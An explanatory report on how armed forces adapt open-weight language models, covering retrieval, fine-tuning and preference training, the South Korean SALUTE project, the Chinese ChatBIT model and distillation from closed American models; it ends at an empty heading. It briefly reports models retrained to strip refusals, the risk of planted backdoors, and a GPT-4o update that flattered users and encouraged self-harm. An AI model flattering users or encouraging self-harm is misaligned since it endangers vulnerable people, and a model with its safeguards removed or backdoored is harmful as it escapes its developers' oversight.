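# How militaries and security services adapt publicly released language models

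## Open-weight models and how a military can adapt them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its abilities depend mostly on its *weights*, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training to improve the model's predictions on an enormous body of text. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Running a finished one requires a copy of the weights, standard software and a suitable computer.

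An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download under the developer's licence. With a *closed model*, the developer keeps control of the weights, and customers use the model through a website, a programming interface or, for some governments, an installation negotiated with the developer. Researchers, defence firms and government agencies in several countries, including China, the United States, South Korea and France, have built on open-weight models for military or security work.

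### What holding the weights allows

An army might, for example, want an assistant for the mechanics who repair one of its armoured vehicles. A mechanic could ask why the transmission overheats in low gear and get an answer based on the maintenance manual. If the army used a closed model as an online service, every question would go to the developer's computers, along with any manual pages sent with it. But the manual may be classified, and the workshop may have no internet connection.

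An army that has a model's weights can run it on an *air-gapped* machine, one cut off from outside networks. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why armed forces want this: an enemy can destroy the data centre or the link to it, and security rules keep classified material off public networks even in peacetime. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, an American firm that sells such local systems, but both reasons hold regardless of the firm's commercial interest. A closed model can also run on a classified network, though the army then needs the developer's agreement.

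Holding the weights also lets the army retrain the model however it likes. Some closed services offer retraining, but on the developer's machines and within the developer's rules. A military may want to train away *refusal*, which is when a model declines to answer because it judges the request unsafe or forbidden. A combat engineer, for example, needs an assistant that will discuss explosives. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Retraining on harmless data sometimes also weakens safeguards by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe this risk in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written on behalf of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

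Finally, the army can keep using the model after the developer objects. The developer may have a case under its licence, but it cannot withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues contrast two releases by the American company OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights, which people now download more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Hugging Face could take the files down, but people would still have the copies they had already downloaded. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) lists this inability to withdraw access among five properties that set open models apart.

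In exchange for this independence, the army has to find its own hardware and staff. When the developer corrects a flaw, the workshop's copy still has it until someone there installs the new version.

People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, also publishes an Open Source AI Definition. Version 1.0 requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It also requires freedom to use the system for any purpose. Most developers release the weights without the training code or the data, and some restrict use. The missing data matters to a military because it can test how a downloaded model behaves but can't inspect what the model was trained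 on. Casper and colleagues warn that when many parties handle a model, any of them could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger.

### Ways to adapt a model, from least effort to most

The easiest method is to write instructions in the prompt, the text that the model receives with each question. The army might tell the model to answer in numbered steps, give torque values in newton metres and refer the mechanic to a supervisor when in doubt. This needs no training and hardly any data. But it gives the model no information beyond the instructions, so the model may rely on general knowledge of vehicles and make up a torque value.

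*Retrieval* deals with that by looking up documents when someone asks a question. The army splits the manual into short sections. A small search model converts each section into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the few sections closest to the mechanic's question and adds them to the prompt. The main requirement is a clean digital copy of the manual. Retrieval leaves the large model unchanged, and when a torque value changes, a clerk replaces one page in the manual.

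Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026) report a close civilian parallel in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*. They compared retrieval with retraining at the carmaker BMW, using 2,168 sections of car user manuals and 3,456 internal fault tickets full of abbreviations and part numbers. They tested two closed OpenAI models and two open-weight Llama models from Meta. Retrieval consistently beat retraining, and with retrieval the open models matched the closed ones. The researchers also counted staff time, at a dollar for each answer a person finds by hand and ten cents for each check of a model's answer. On the fault tickets, an unadapted model cost $1.43 per question, more than having staff find every answer by hand. GPT-4o both wrote the test questions and graded the answers, so the exact margins deserve some caution.

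*Fine-tuning* changes the weights themselves through further training on example questions and answers. The army would need at least thousands of pairs. Sturm and colleagues had GPT-4o write 13,936 training pairs from the car manuals, and FitzGerald and colleagues used models to produce 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*, and it is a large part of why small teams can assemble such collections. Distillation also passes on the first model's mistakes. A fine-tuned assistant would probably pick up the manual's vocabulary and step-by-step style, but it could still get a torque value wrong because fine-tuning does not make it look up the number.

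Fine-tuning every weight takes far more memory than running the model. A popular shortcut, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small add-on parts. *HPC-LLM* (2026) recommends it where computing is scarce. Suppose one block of the model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds to this grid the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by *r* and *r* by 4,096, and trains only the thin ones. With *r* set to 64, as in the BMW experiments, the army trains 524,288 numbers for that block, about 3% of the block's total. A variant called QLoRA saves more memory by also compressing the frozen weights, though *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that it had not been shown to match the quality of full fine-tuning at the larger sizes tested.

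*Preference training* uses pairs of answers to the same question, one better and one worse, to make the model favour the better kind. For the overheating transmission, the better answer might start with a warning to chock the wheels, while the worse one reads just as smoothly but omits the warning. An older form of the method first trains a separate model to score answers. The newer direct preference optimization learns from the pairs alone, which saves a good deal of computing. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), a project of two South Korean universities and the defence firm Hanwha Systems, built about 19,000 defence pairs of this kind and mixed them with 273,000 general ones. It used a model to write the worse answers, with deliberate faults.

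*Continued pretraining* trains the model further on raw text, without questions, as in its original training. A single manual is far too little text for this. The BMW manuals come to roughly 230,000 tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text. Park and colleagues used about 107 million, some 460 times as many, filtered from 8,119 American doctrinal and government documents. The army in the example would have to gather the manuals for its whole fleet, and probably its doctrine and repair records as well.

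Gathering and cleaning the data takes more effort than training the model. For a model with eight billion weights, Park and colleagues needed about 4 hours of processor time for continued pretraining, 102 for fine-tuning and 60 for preference training. Two or three Nvidia B200 chips could do this in roughly three days, which a university could easily afford. But these figures cover only the final training and leave out data preparation and any failed attempts. FitzGerald and colleagues did more than forty full fine-tuning runs.

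Whether this training beats simple retrieval depends on the task. Park and colleagues gave retrieval to an ordinary model of the same size, and its score on their multiple-choice defence test rose from 77% to 81%. Their own trained model scored 86% and answered about ten times faster. The BMW test seemed to show the opposite, but its search index contained the right passages, whereas the Korean team had removed the passages on which it based its questions to keep the test fair. The BMW test resembles a mechanic looking up a torque value, while the Korean test may be closer to an officer asking a broad question about doctrine.

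Adapting someone else's finished model also has limits. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compared adding specialist text at the end of training with mixing it in from the start, in three fields that ranged from symbolic music to mathematical proofs. Mixing it in from the start worked better, even when the specialist text made up only 1–5% of the total, and the gain was largest in fields whose text least resembles ordinary web pages. Classified procedures are presumably such a field, but a military that downloads its base model can't mix them into the original training.

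*Compression* usually follows the other steps. The most common form stores each weight in fewer binary digits, or bits. A model with 20 billion weights takes up about 40 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 10 at four bits, though this can make the model less accurate. The simplest methods need no further training, and FitzGerald and colleagues compressed their model this way after fine-tuning it. In their tests, its base model, gpt-oss-20b, ran at 262 tokens a second on a high-end desktop graphics card and 23 on a MacBook Air laptop. Even the slower speed is faster than most people read, so the mechanic could use the assistant on a laptop in the field.

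### The main model families

Six families of open-weight models recur in military projects. Llama comes from Meta, gpt-oss from OpenAI and Nemotron from the chipmaker Nvidia, all American companies. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025 as its first open-weight language model since 2019. Qwen comes from the Chinese technology group Alibaba, DeepSeek from a Hangzhou start-up of the same name, and Mistral from a French company of the same name. A figure such as "8B" in a model's name gives its number of weights in billions. The families are not entirely separate. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) recounts that many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama. By September 2025, Qwen had overtaken Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face. The best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones.

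### How to judge evidence of military use

Download counts are weak evidence of who uses a model or for what. Anyone with enough hardware can run a model privately, without the developer seeing who is using it or why, and Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no central source has complete information. Outsiders therefore have to rely on documents, which fall into six kinds, listed here from weakest to strongest evidence.

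| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | A team altered a model and tested it | Whether any unit has it, or wants it |
| Patent | An organisation claims rights in a design | Whether anyone built the design |
| Tender | An agency has asked firms to bid for specified work | Whether anyone won the work and delivered it |
| Signed contract | An agency has committed itself to a supplier | Whether the system works and outlasts its trial |
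| Approved system | Officials have cleared the software for a given network or purpose | How many people use it, and for what |
| Documented use in operations | Identifiable personnel used it on a real task | How much it affected the outcome |

Papers are the easiest of these to read too much into, because they describe a working model in detail and often carry the name of a military institute or an arms company. Hanwha Systems supplied most of the funding for *SALUTE*, and three of its employees are among the authors. Even so, Park and colleagues offer the model for research and evaluation only, and state that they do not intend it for real-world operations. A good score on a test that the same team designed does not show that mechanics rely on the model's answers.

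A tender is better evidence of demand, since it comes from the prospective user and may set out a budget and a timetable. But if the army advertises for a maintenance assistant built on Qwen, it might still cancel the purchase, reject every bid or let the winning bidder supply a different model. The name in the notice can also be ambiguous. "DeepSeek" may refer to the company's online service, its full published model or a much smaller one distilled from it.

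Because of secrecy, public evidence understates military use. Armed forces have reasons to hide the systems they depend on most, and a developer can't detect the use of a downloaded model on an air-gapped system. A project known only from a paper may have ended there or entered service without any public record.

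## SALUTE: a South Korean defence firm adapts a Chinese model

In September 2026, Park and colleagues published a detailed account of the SALUTE project, in which they adapted a released model for military use. Hanwha Systems, a South Korean maker of radars and command systems, provided 96% of the funding. The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, on public documents of the American armed forces and called the result Salute-LLM. They used continued pretraining, then fine-tuning, then preference training, and tested the model after each stage. They report that neither TRACLM nor EdgeRunner 20B, two models tuned for American soldiers, had gone through all three.

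Alibaba publishes two versions of Qwen3-8B. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base only to continue a text, and trained the other version to answer questions as well. Park and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which affects how large their improvement looks.

### Preparing the training material

The team's 8,119 documents were manuals, regulations and other publications from five public American collections. They contained 126 million tokens, or roughly 95 million English words. The Marine Corps supplied the most text, followed by the Army and the Air Force.

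Most of the work was cleaning the documents. The team converted the PDF files into plain text with headings so that a program could split each document by section. They removed contents pages and reference lists, then near-duplicate passages, which left about 121 million tokens.

To find the poor passages, the team had Qwen3-30B, a larger Alibaba model, score 15,000 passages from 0 to 10 for military usefulness and clean writing. Scoring the whole collection this way would have taken too much computing, so they trained a much smaller model to imitate the scores. On passages held back from its training, its ranking agreed well with the larger model's (a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect). The team discarded the lowest-scoring 15% of passages and kept about 107 million tokens. Discarding nothing or discarding 30% gave slightly worse models.

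The team created questions and answers for fine-tuning from a tenth of the doctrinal passages and 89,017 official news items spanning ten years, mostly American but with 9,460 from the British government. Qwen3-30B first assigned each passage one of eight question types, such as explaining a procedure or the purpose of an exercise, or rejected it as unsuitable. It then wrote several questions per passage and answered each one using the original passage and three related ones that a search program had found. One typical question asks for the six steps of dynamic targeting, which the answer lists as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

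This produced about 255,000 pairs, nearly two-thirds of them from news, with none of the answers written by a person. The process is a form of distillation, but the larger model had the relevant text in its prompt, so its answers could contain facts it had never learned.

To make the preference pairs, the team sampled 20,000 questions from the same set and kept the existing answers as the better ones. It instructed Qwen3-30B to write a worse answer to each question, with a specified flaw such as omitting a condition, making an unsupported claim or confusing two units' roles. About 19,000 pairs passed a check for faulty output.

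### The three stages of training

In continued pretraining, the model went through the military text once. The weights that help predict the next word of a Marine Corps manual also help with arithmetic and everyday English. Training only on manuals could have weakened these other abilities, because no training example would have penalised the decline. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. The usual remedy is to mix in general text, so that an adjustment that damages general ability also raises the error that training is meant to reduce. Park and colleagues added 10 million tokens of ordinary web text, about 9% of the mixture.

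The firm fine-tuned the model in two rounds. In the first, it combined the 255,000 defence pairs with 939,000 general ones from Tulu 3, a public collection, and trained the model on the full mixture twice. In the second, it kept all the defence pairs but only 100,000 general ones, which raised the defence share from 21% to 72%.

Including general question-and-answer material in the fine-tuning data seems to have helped the model with military questions as well as general ones. When the team fine-tuned on defence pairs alone, the model scored 81.6% on multiple-choice defence questions, against 85.1% with the mixture. Its average on general tests was also lower, at 56.0 against 61.7. The comparison is imperfect because the defence-only version went through its pairs twice and the other version three times.

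Preference training reversed the proportions. Defence pairs made up only about 7% of the mixture, and their purpose was to stop the military knowledge from fading. The method, direct preference optimization, keeps a frozen copy of the model from before this stage and compares the two. For each pair it reduces the quantity

−log σ( β × [ log( p(better) / p₀(better) ) − log( p(worse) / p₀(worse) ) ] )

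Here *p* is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and *p₀* is the frozen copy's. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which the team set to 0.1, controls how strongly the changes count. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the penalty is 0.69. If training makes the better answer 100 times as probable as before and the worse one a hundredth as probable, the bracket rises to 9.2 and the penalty falls to 0.34. For an answer of 150 tokens, a hundredfold increase requires raising the probability of each token by only about 3% on average. As the bracket grows, the penalty falls more and more slowly, so moving the model further from the copy has less effect on it.

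The team also lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments, as training went on. The rate was sixteen times smaller in preference training than in continued pretraining.

### The test and the scores

Park and colleagues wrote their own test because the existing military ones were unsuitable or unavailable to them. JointStaffBench, for example, is open only to eligible government or allied personnel. They excluded 1,200 passages from all training and had Qwen3-30B write 8,163 questions about them, then convert these into four-option multiple-choice questions. GPT-5, a closed OpenAI model, graded the questions for validity and, for multiple choice, for difficulty. The team kept 2,638 written-answer questions and 973 multiple-choice ones.

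| Model | Multiple choice, % correct | Written answers, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base (raw) | 72.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-8B (ready-made) | 77.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3-8B with retrieval | 80.9 | 60.4 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 63.0 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 78.1 | 62.8 |
| Salute-LLM | 86.0 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5 | 92.2 | 72.3 |

Salute-LLM answered about 136 more of the 973 multiple-choice questions correctly than the raw model, a gain of about 14 percentage points. Chance moves a score on a test of this length by only two or three points either way, so the improvement on this test is real. Salute-LLM also beat Qwen3-30B, the larger model that wrote the questions. Qwen3-30B had the source passage in its prompt when it wrote them but not when it took the test.

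The team also trained versions that skipped some of the stages.

| Training | Multiple choice, % correct | Written answers, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | 56.0 |
| Continued pretraining only | 78.5 | 60.7 |
| Fine-tuning only | 80.3 | 62.1 |
| Continued pretraining, then fine-tuning | 85.1 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 84.6 | 63.5 |
| All three | 86.0 | 64.5 |

Park and colleagues conclude that each training stage adds a distinct benefit, but the multiple-choice scores support this only weakly. Preference training added 4.3 points to a model that had skipped continued pretraining, but only 0.9 points, or nine questions, to one that had gone through it. Leaving out continued pretraining lowered the score by 1.4 points, or fourteen questions. Differences this small could be chance, and the team reports no repeat runs to check. An army short of time could probably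 skip continued pretraining, and most of the document cleaning it requires, without scoring much lower on a test like this one.

General ability fell only slightly. The published averages show a rise, from 64.0 for the raw model to 64.7 for Salute-LLM, but the second figure includes a test of following exact instructions that the raw model was not given. On the five tests given to both models, which cover general knowledge, truthfulness, arithmetic and science, the average fell from 64.0 to 63.0 after continued pretraining and 61.1 after fine-tuning, then recovered to 63.4 after preference training. On following exact instructions, Salute-LLM scored 71.0, compared with 76.3 for the ready-made Qwen3-8B.

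### How far the scores can be trusted

Salute-LLM's headline gain of 14 points is over the raw model, which no army would issue to its staff. Its lead over the ready-made version, which is the free alternative, is 8.7 points, or 5.1 if the army adds retrieval.

The test also closely resembles the training material. Qwen3-30B wrote both, using the same eight question types, so some of Salute-LLM's advantage may come from familiarity with how that model phrases questions and answers. The team kept the test passages out of the training data, which prevented simple memorisation, but it did not hold back whole documents, so Salute-LLM may have trained on neighbouring pages of the same manual. GPT-5's score also needs caution because GPT-5 had already filtered the test, removing questions whose answers it judged wrong.

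Five practitioners from a defence company reviewed 400 of the questions, and all 400 passed. But a reviewer accepted a question even if it failed one of the four or five criteria, so a question with a factual error could still pass. On the criterion with the most failures, 13% of the individual judgements were negative.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model graded the written answers. As a check, two people with defence experience graded answers to 100 of the questions from three of the models. They ranked the three in the same order as gpt-oss-120b had, with scores of 62.8 for Salute-LLM, 59.5 for Qwen3-30B and 55.4 for the ready-made Qwen3-8B. The ranking therefore probably doesn't depend on the machine grader.

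The written answers improved mainly in completeness, which scored 12 points higher for Salute-LLM than for the raw model, while correctness rose by less than 6. Some of this improvement may come from the general training data rather than the military documents. Tulu-3-8B, a model built on Llama with the Tulu 3 data and no military training, scored 60.8 on written answers, well above either version of Qwen3-8B. Park and colleagues used much of the same data as their general material, but they did not train Qwen on that data alone, which would have shown how much the military documents added.

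The results on procedures matter most for the mechanic with the overheating transmission. On multiple-choice questions about steps and structures, Salute-LLM scored 80.5%, compared with 73.5% for the ready-made model. Salute-LLM still got about one in five questions wrong, even though the correct answer was among the options.

Training on news has a clearer benefit, at least for a while. When asked about a speech by Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, the ready-made Qwen3-8B disputed the premise, named Hegseth's predecessor and wrongly described James Mattis as Secretary of the Army. Salute-LLM answered correctly, but it will also go out of date, and updating it requires more training.

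The test covers public, English-language and mostly American knowledge. Park and colleagues acknowledge that it is a poor measure of what the model knows about other countries' doctrine or classified procedures. South Korean soldiers would presumably want to ask questions in Korean about Korean rules, but the team did not test the model in Korean or on those rules. No one tried the model in an exercise or a headquarters.

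### What the adaptation cost

The three stages took about 166 chip-hours in total on Nvidia B200s. Park and colleagues do not give a price, so the cost has to be estimated from market rates. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists an average of $3.68 per chip-hour for a B200 in April 2026, probably close to when the team trained the model. Prices rose during the year, and Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a November median of $7.99 for chips rented on demand. Chiang's *NVIDIA B200 Pricing* compares nine providers and reports list prices from $4.11 to $14.24.

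The team also trained the versions that skipped stages or used different data. If each run took as long as the matching part of the main run, these added about 250 chip-hours, bringing the total to about 416.

| Price per chip-hour | Final model only (166 hours) | With the comparison runs (about 416 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| $3.68 (SemiAnalysis, April 2026) | $610 | $1,500 |
| $7.99 (Sarı, November 2026) | $1,330 | $3,300 |
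| $14.24 (highest price in Chiang) | $2,360 | $5,900 |

These figures assume that the team rented exactly the chips it needed and that no run failed. They also leave out the computing used to produce the training material, which may have been considerable. Source passages averaged 595 tokens. If the three supporting passages were of similar length, Qwen3-30B had to process about 600 million tokens just to write the answers, more than five times the text used in continued pretraining.

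Staff probably cost far more than either. Employing one person for a year at $60,000 would cost about 45 times as much as the final training run at the November median price. Even so, almost any army could afford a project of this kind, and so could many other organisations.

Park and colleagues plan to release the model, data and code only to approved applicants, for research, with a list of prohibited uses. These terms would be stricter than Alibaba's, since it released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't ban military use. But controlling access to the model would have limited effect, because the paper includes the prompts, the main training settings and the addresses of the source websites. A team that was refused access could build something similar for a few thousand dollars in training costs, plus labour.

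### Hanwha's contract for a Korean command system

Hanwha Systems has a contract for a military language model, but nothing public connects it to SALUTE. On 1 December 2026 the company announced an agreement with a South Korean state institute for defence technology. 류 (2026) reports in *한화시스템, 전장 판단 돕는 국방 특화 AI 개발…2030년까지 구축* that Hanwha and partners including Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, will develop a defence model by May 2030. The model is meant for the armed forces' next command system and must run on closed military networks. Planned functions include combining drone images, radio traffic and radar signals, recommending weapons and drafting courses of action. Salute-LLM has none of these functions; it handles only text and answers questions about published documents.

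The budget is also much larger, at 24.2 billion won (about $17 million at 1,450 won to the dollar), according to 강 (2026), *242억원 '국방 특화 LLM' 사업 한화·네이버클라우드 컨소시엄 우협 선정*. It pays for a general defence model, a model for joint operations, and collecting and standardising battlefield data from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other bodies. SALUTE's developers avoided that last task by using documents that the American forces had already published.

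A Chinese base model seems an unlikely choice for the command system. In July 2025 Hanwha signed a pact with Naver Cloud and more than ten universities to build defence AI on domestic technology and reduce dependence on foreign services, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development*. 유 (2026) reports in *네이버는 지휘통제, SKT는 특화 LLM···IT 기업의 '국방 AI' 출사표* that concerns about security and control of data severely restrict the use of foreign AI in South Korean defence. Hanwha may have backed SALUTE mainly to learn the method, which would also work with a Korean model and Korean documents.

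## ChatBIT and other American models in Chinese military research

ChatBIT, a Chinese chatbot for military questions, is probably the most cited example of a military adapting a released American model. Two accounts made it widely known at the start of November 2024: *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), from the news agency Reuters, and *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), from the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. Both relied on a short paper in a Chinese defence journal. Later accounts have credited ChatBIT with much more than its developers reported.

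### What the researchers built

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatBIT. Three of its six authors work at the Beijing Institute of Technology, presumably the source of the model's name, and one works at Minzu University. The other two work at the Academy of Military Sciences, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Beijing's natural science foundation, a civilian fund, provided the grant. Military researchers therefore took part, but the affiliations and funding don't show that the PLA ordered the work.

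"Open-source intelligence" means intelligence gathered from public material such as news reports, and is unrelated to open-source software. Zhang and colleagues wanted a model that could help analysts with this material, but found that existing models made up too much. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights. They probably used low-rank adaptation, since Cheung cites their paper when describing that shortcut.

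ChatBIT's 100,000 records were an ordinary number for teaching a model how to answer military questions, though too few to add much knowledge. The SALUTE team used 255,000 defence pairs, and the makers of Vicuna, the chatbot against which Zhang and colleagues tested theirs, used about 70,000 conversations. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens in most models' training. Those trillions are used in a model's original training, which the Chinese team did not have to repeat because it started from released weights, and fine-tuning takes far less data.

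### What the test measured

ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B by 2.4 points on BLEU, 3.2 on ROUGE-1, 2.3 on ROUGE-2 and 1.6 on ROUGE-L. All four scores measure how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer. Researchers devised BLEU to grade machine translation and ROUGE to grade summaries.

In its basic form, ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the model's answer. ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L takes the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the reference. BLEU starts from the model's answer instead:

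BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here *p₁* is the share of the answer's single words that occur in the reference, *p₂* is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to *p₄*. *B* is 1 unless the answer is shorter than the reference, when it falls below 1 so that a model can't score well by giving only a few words that are likely to match.

Suppose an analyst asks about a missile, and the reference answer is "The missile has a range of 300 kilometres".

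| Model's answer | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The missile has a range of 800 kilometres" (wrong) | 70.7 | 87.5 | 71.4 | 87.5 |
| "It can hit targets 300 km away" (right) | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |

The wrong answer scores much higher because it gets seven of the eight words right, and an error in the range counts no more than an error in the word "the". These scores can't establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information than Vicuna.

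The margins are also small given that the test favoured ChatBIT. Fine-tuning on a collection of questions and answers teaches a model the usual length and phrasing of those answers. If the test questions came from the same collection, as they often do, fine-tuning would have moved ChatBIT's wording closer to the reference answers even if it added no new facts. The fine-tuning data was presumably also in Chinese. Cheung reports that Chinese researchers consider the shortage of Chinese text in Llama's training a handicap, and Vicuna had the same handicap.

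Cheung calls ChatBIT "a powerful model" and relays two sample answers. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described its work correctly, while Vicuna got it wrong. Asked about a Chinese method of rating weapons by their contribution to combat power, ChatBIT answered in depth and Vicuna superficially. The developers chose these examples, so they are a poor guide to the average answer. Pomfret and Pang found no statement on whether ChatBIT had entered service. ChatBIT's developers mentioned strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions only as possible later uses.

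### The claim of 90% of GPT-4's performance

Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4. GovCon Exec, a trade publication, turned this into a claim that ChatBIT itself is almost as capable as GPT-4. The 90% figure comes from a test that compared Vicuna with a different OpenAI product more than a year before the ChatBIT paper.

LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) is a blog post by the university researchers who made the chatbot of that name. They put 80 questions to Vicuna and ChatGPT, then had GPT-4 grade the answers out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The researchers called the exercise "fun and non-scientific". Cheung cites the same post but says Vicuna reached 90% of the performance of *GPT-4*, which was only the judge. Reuters interviewed Cheung for its story, so a single mistake may explain both accounts.

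Three months later the group ran a harder test, again with GPT-4 as judge. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of ten, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 and Vicuna-13B scored 6.39, or 71% of GPT-4's score. Vicuna trailed GPT-4 most in coding, mathematics and extracting information from text. Extracting information is a large part of an intelligence analyst's work. Beating Vicuna by two or three points on a measure of word overlap therefore doesn't show that ChatBIT is close to GPT-4.

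### Which Llama it was

Accounts also disagree about the base model. Zhang and colleagues call it "LLaMA-13B", with no version number and with the capital letters that Meta used for its first release. Pomfret and Pang's story originally named "Llama 2 13B" and dated its release to February 2023. That date fits only the first LLaMA, since Meta announced Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Reuters seems to have noticed the problem. The version that Dawn printed as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) omits the date, and the one in Pakistan Today omits both the date and the "2".

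Cheung's article has the same contradiction. It calls the base a version of Llama 2, but says it was trained on a trillion tokens of text and introduced in a February 2023 paper, details that belong to the first LLaMA. The choice of Vicuna for comparison doesn't show which model was the base, because LMSYS moved Vicuna from LLaMA to Llama 2 in August 2023. Still, the base was almost certainly the first LLaMA, because the name in the paper and both descriptions of the model fit it.

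The version matters because Meta offered Llama 2 for general download but gave out the first LLaMA only for non-commercial research, approving applicants case by case, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Someone soon leaked the first model's weights on the message board 4chan, and users reposted them elsewhere, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The ChatBIT team may have had Meta's approval through one of the universities or may have used a leaked copy. If the copy was leaked, the most famous example of the dangers of open release began with weights that Meta had tried to restrict. The licences of both versions ban military use, so the work probably broke Meta's terms either way.

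### Meta's reply and the other papers of 2024

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of Meta's models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A Meta spokesperson added that one "outdated" American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. The spokesperson's comment implies that the use was harmless, which is in some tension with Montgomery's objection but seems right in the case of ChatBIT. China's defence ministry and the researchers did not reply to Reuters.

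ChatBIT was one of several such projects. Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to plan how a fighter might jam enemy radar in self-defence. They combined it with a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Llama 2 chose the overall jamming settings, and the agent continually adjusted them as the enemy manoeuvred. Cheung reports that this raised the reward by about 25–31% in simulation. The researchers defined the reward themselves, and it doesn't directly measure a pilot's chance of survival.

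Researchers at an institute of Norinco, a state arms maker, studied how to use Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises, so that the troops respond to terrain and threats with more variety than fixed scripts allow. Their paper includes a design for training the 70-billion-parameter version.

Chinese police researchers proposed using Llama to extract facts from reports, summarise incidents, sort them by type and suggest which calls officers should answer first. Cheung's heading describes Llama-based models as "deployed" for policing and electronic warfare, but the article describes a jamming simulation and police methods still under study, for instance in the city of Yueqing. Cheung told Reuters that the research was the first substantial evidence of PLA experts systematically trying to use open models. The range of institutions involved supports that, though none of the papers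 shows a unit relying on such a model.

### Closed models as teachers

In July 2026 Reuters and Jamestown reported that Chinese military researchers were also using closed American models. The Reuters story, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), described how they had trained domestic systems on outputs from models made by OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. It drew on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Cheung (2026) analysed over 60 of the papers and published the results separately as *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. Reuters checked the literature and added about two dozen cases.

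Distillation trains one model on the answers of another, the "teacher". It works even when the teacher is closed, because the trainers need the weights only of the model they are training.

The clearest military example comes from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. Its researchers wanted a model to write short descriptions of what code does. GPT-3.5 could do this, but they considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. To get a model that could run entirely inside military networks, they trained a smaller Chinese model on code summaries written by GPT-3.5. They found no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision.

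Some details of this case are unclear. The Reuters story, reprinted in full by Aaj News as *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), describes the code as "sensitive", but the researchers presumably didn't send OpenAI the classified code they were trying to protect. Reuters calls 96941 an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles, because that service's unit numbers begin with 96.

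Reuters and Cheung between them identify three cases in which researchers with military, police or arms-industry ties distilled a named American model.

| Researchers | American model | What they took from it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 96941 | GPT-3.5 | Summaries of program code | Summarising code on military networks |
| North University of China, which has close ties to the arms industry | Claude 3 Haiku | Artificial training examples | Sorting text for social media monitoring and content moderation |
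| Xidian University, with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police | InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model | Eight answers per question, with weak ones corrected by hand | Improving a smaller model's step-by-step reasoning |

### How strong the 2026 evidence is

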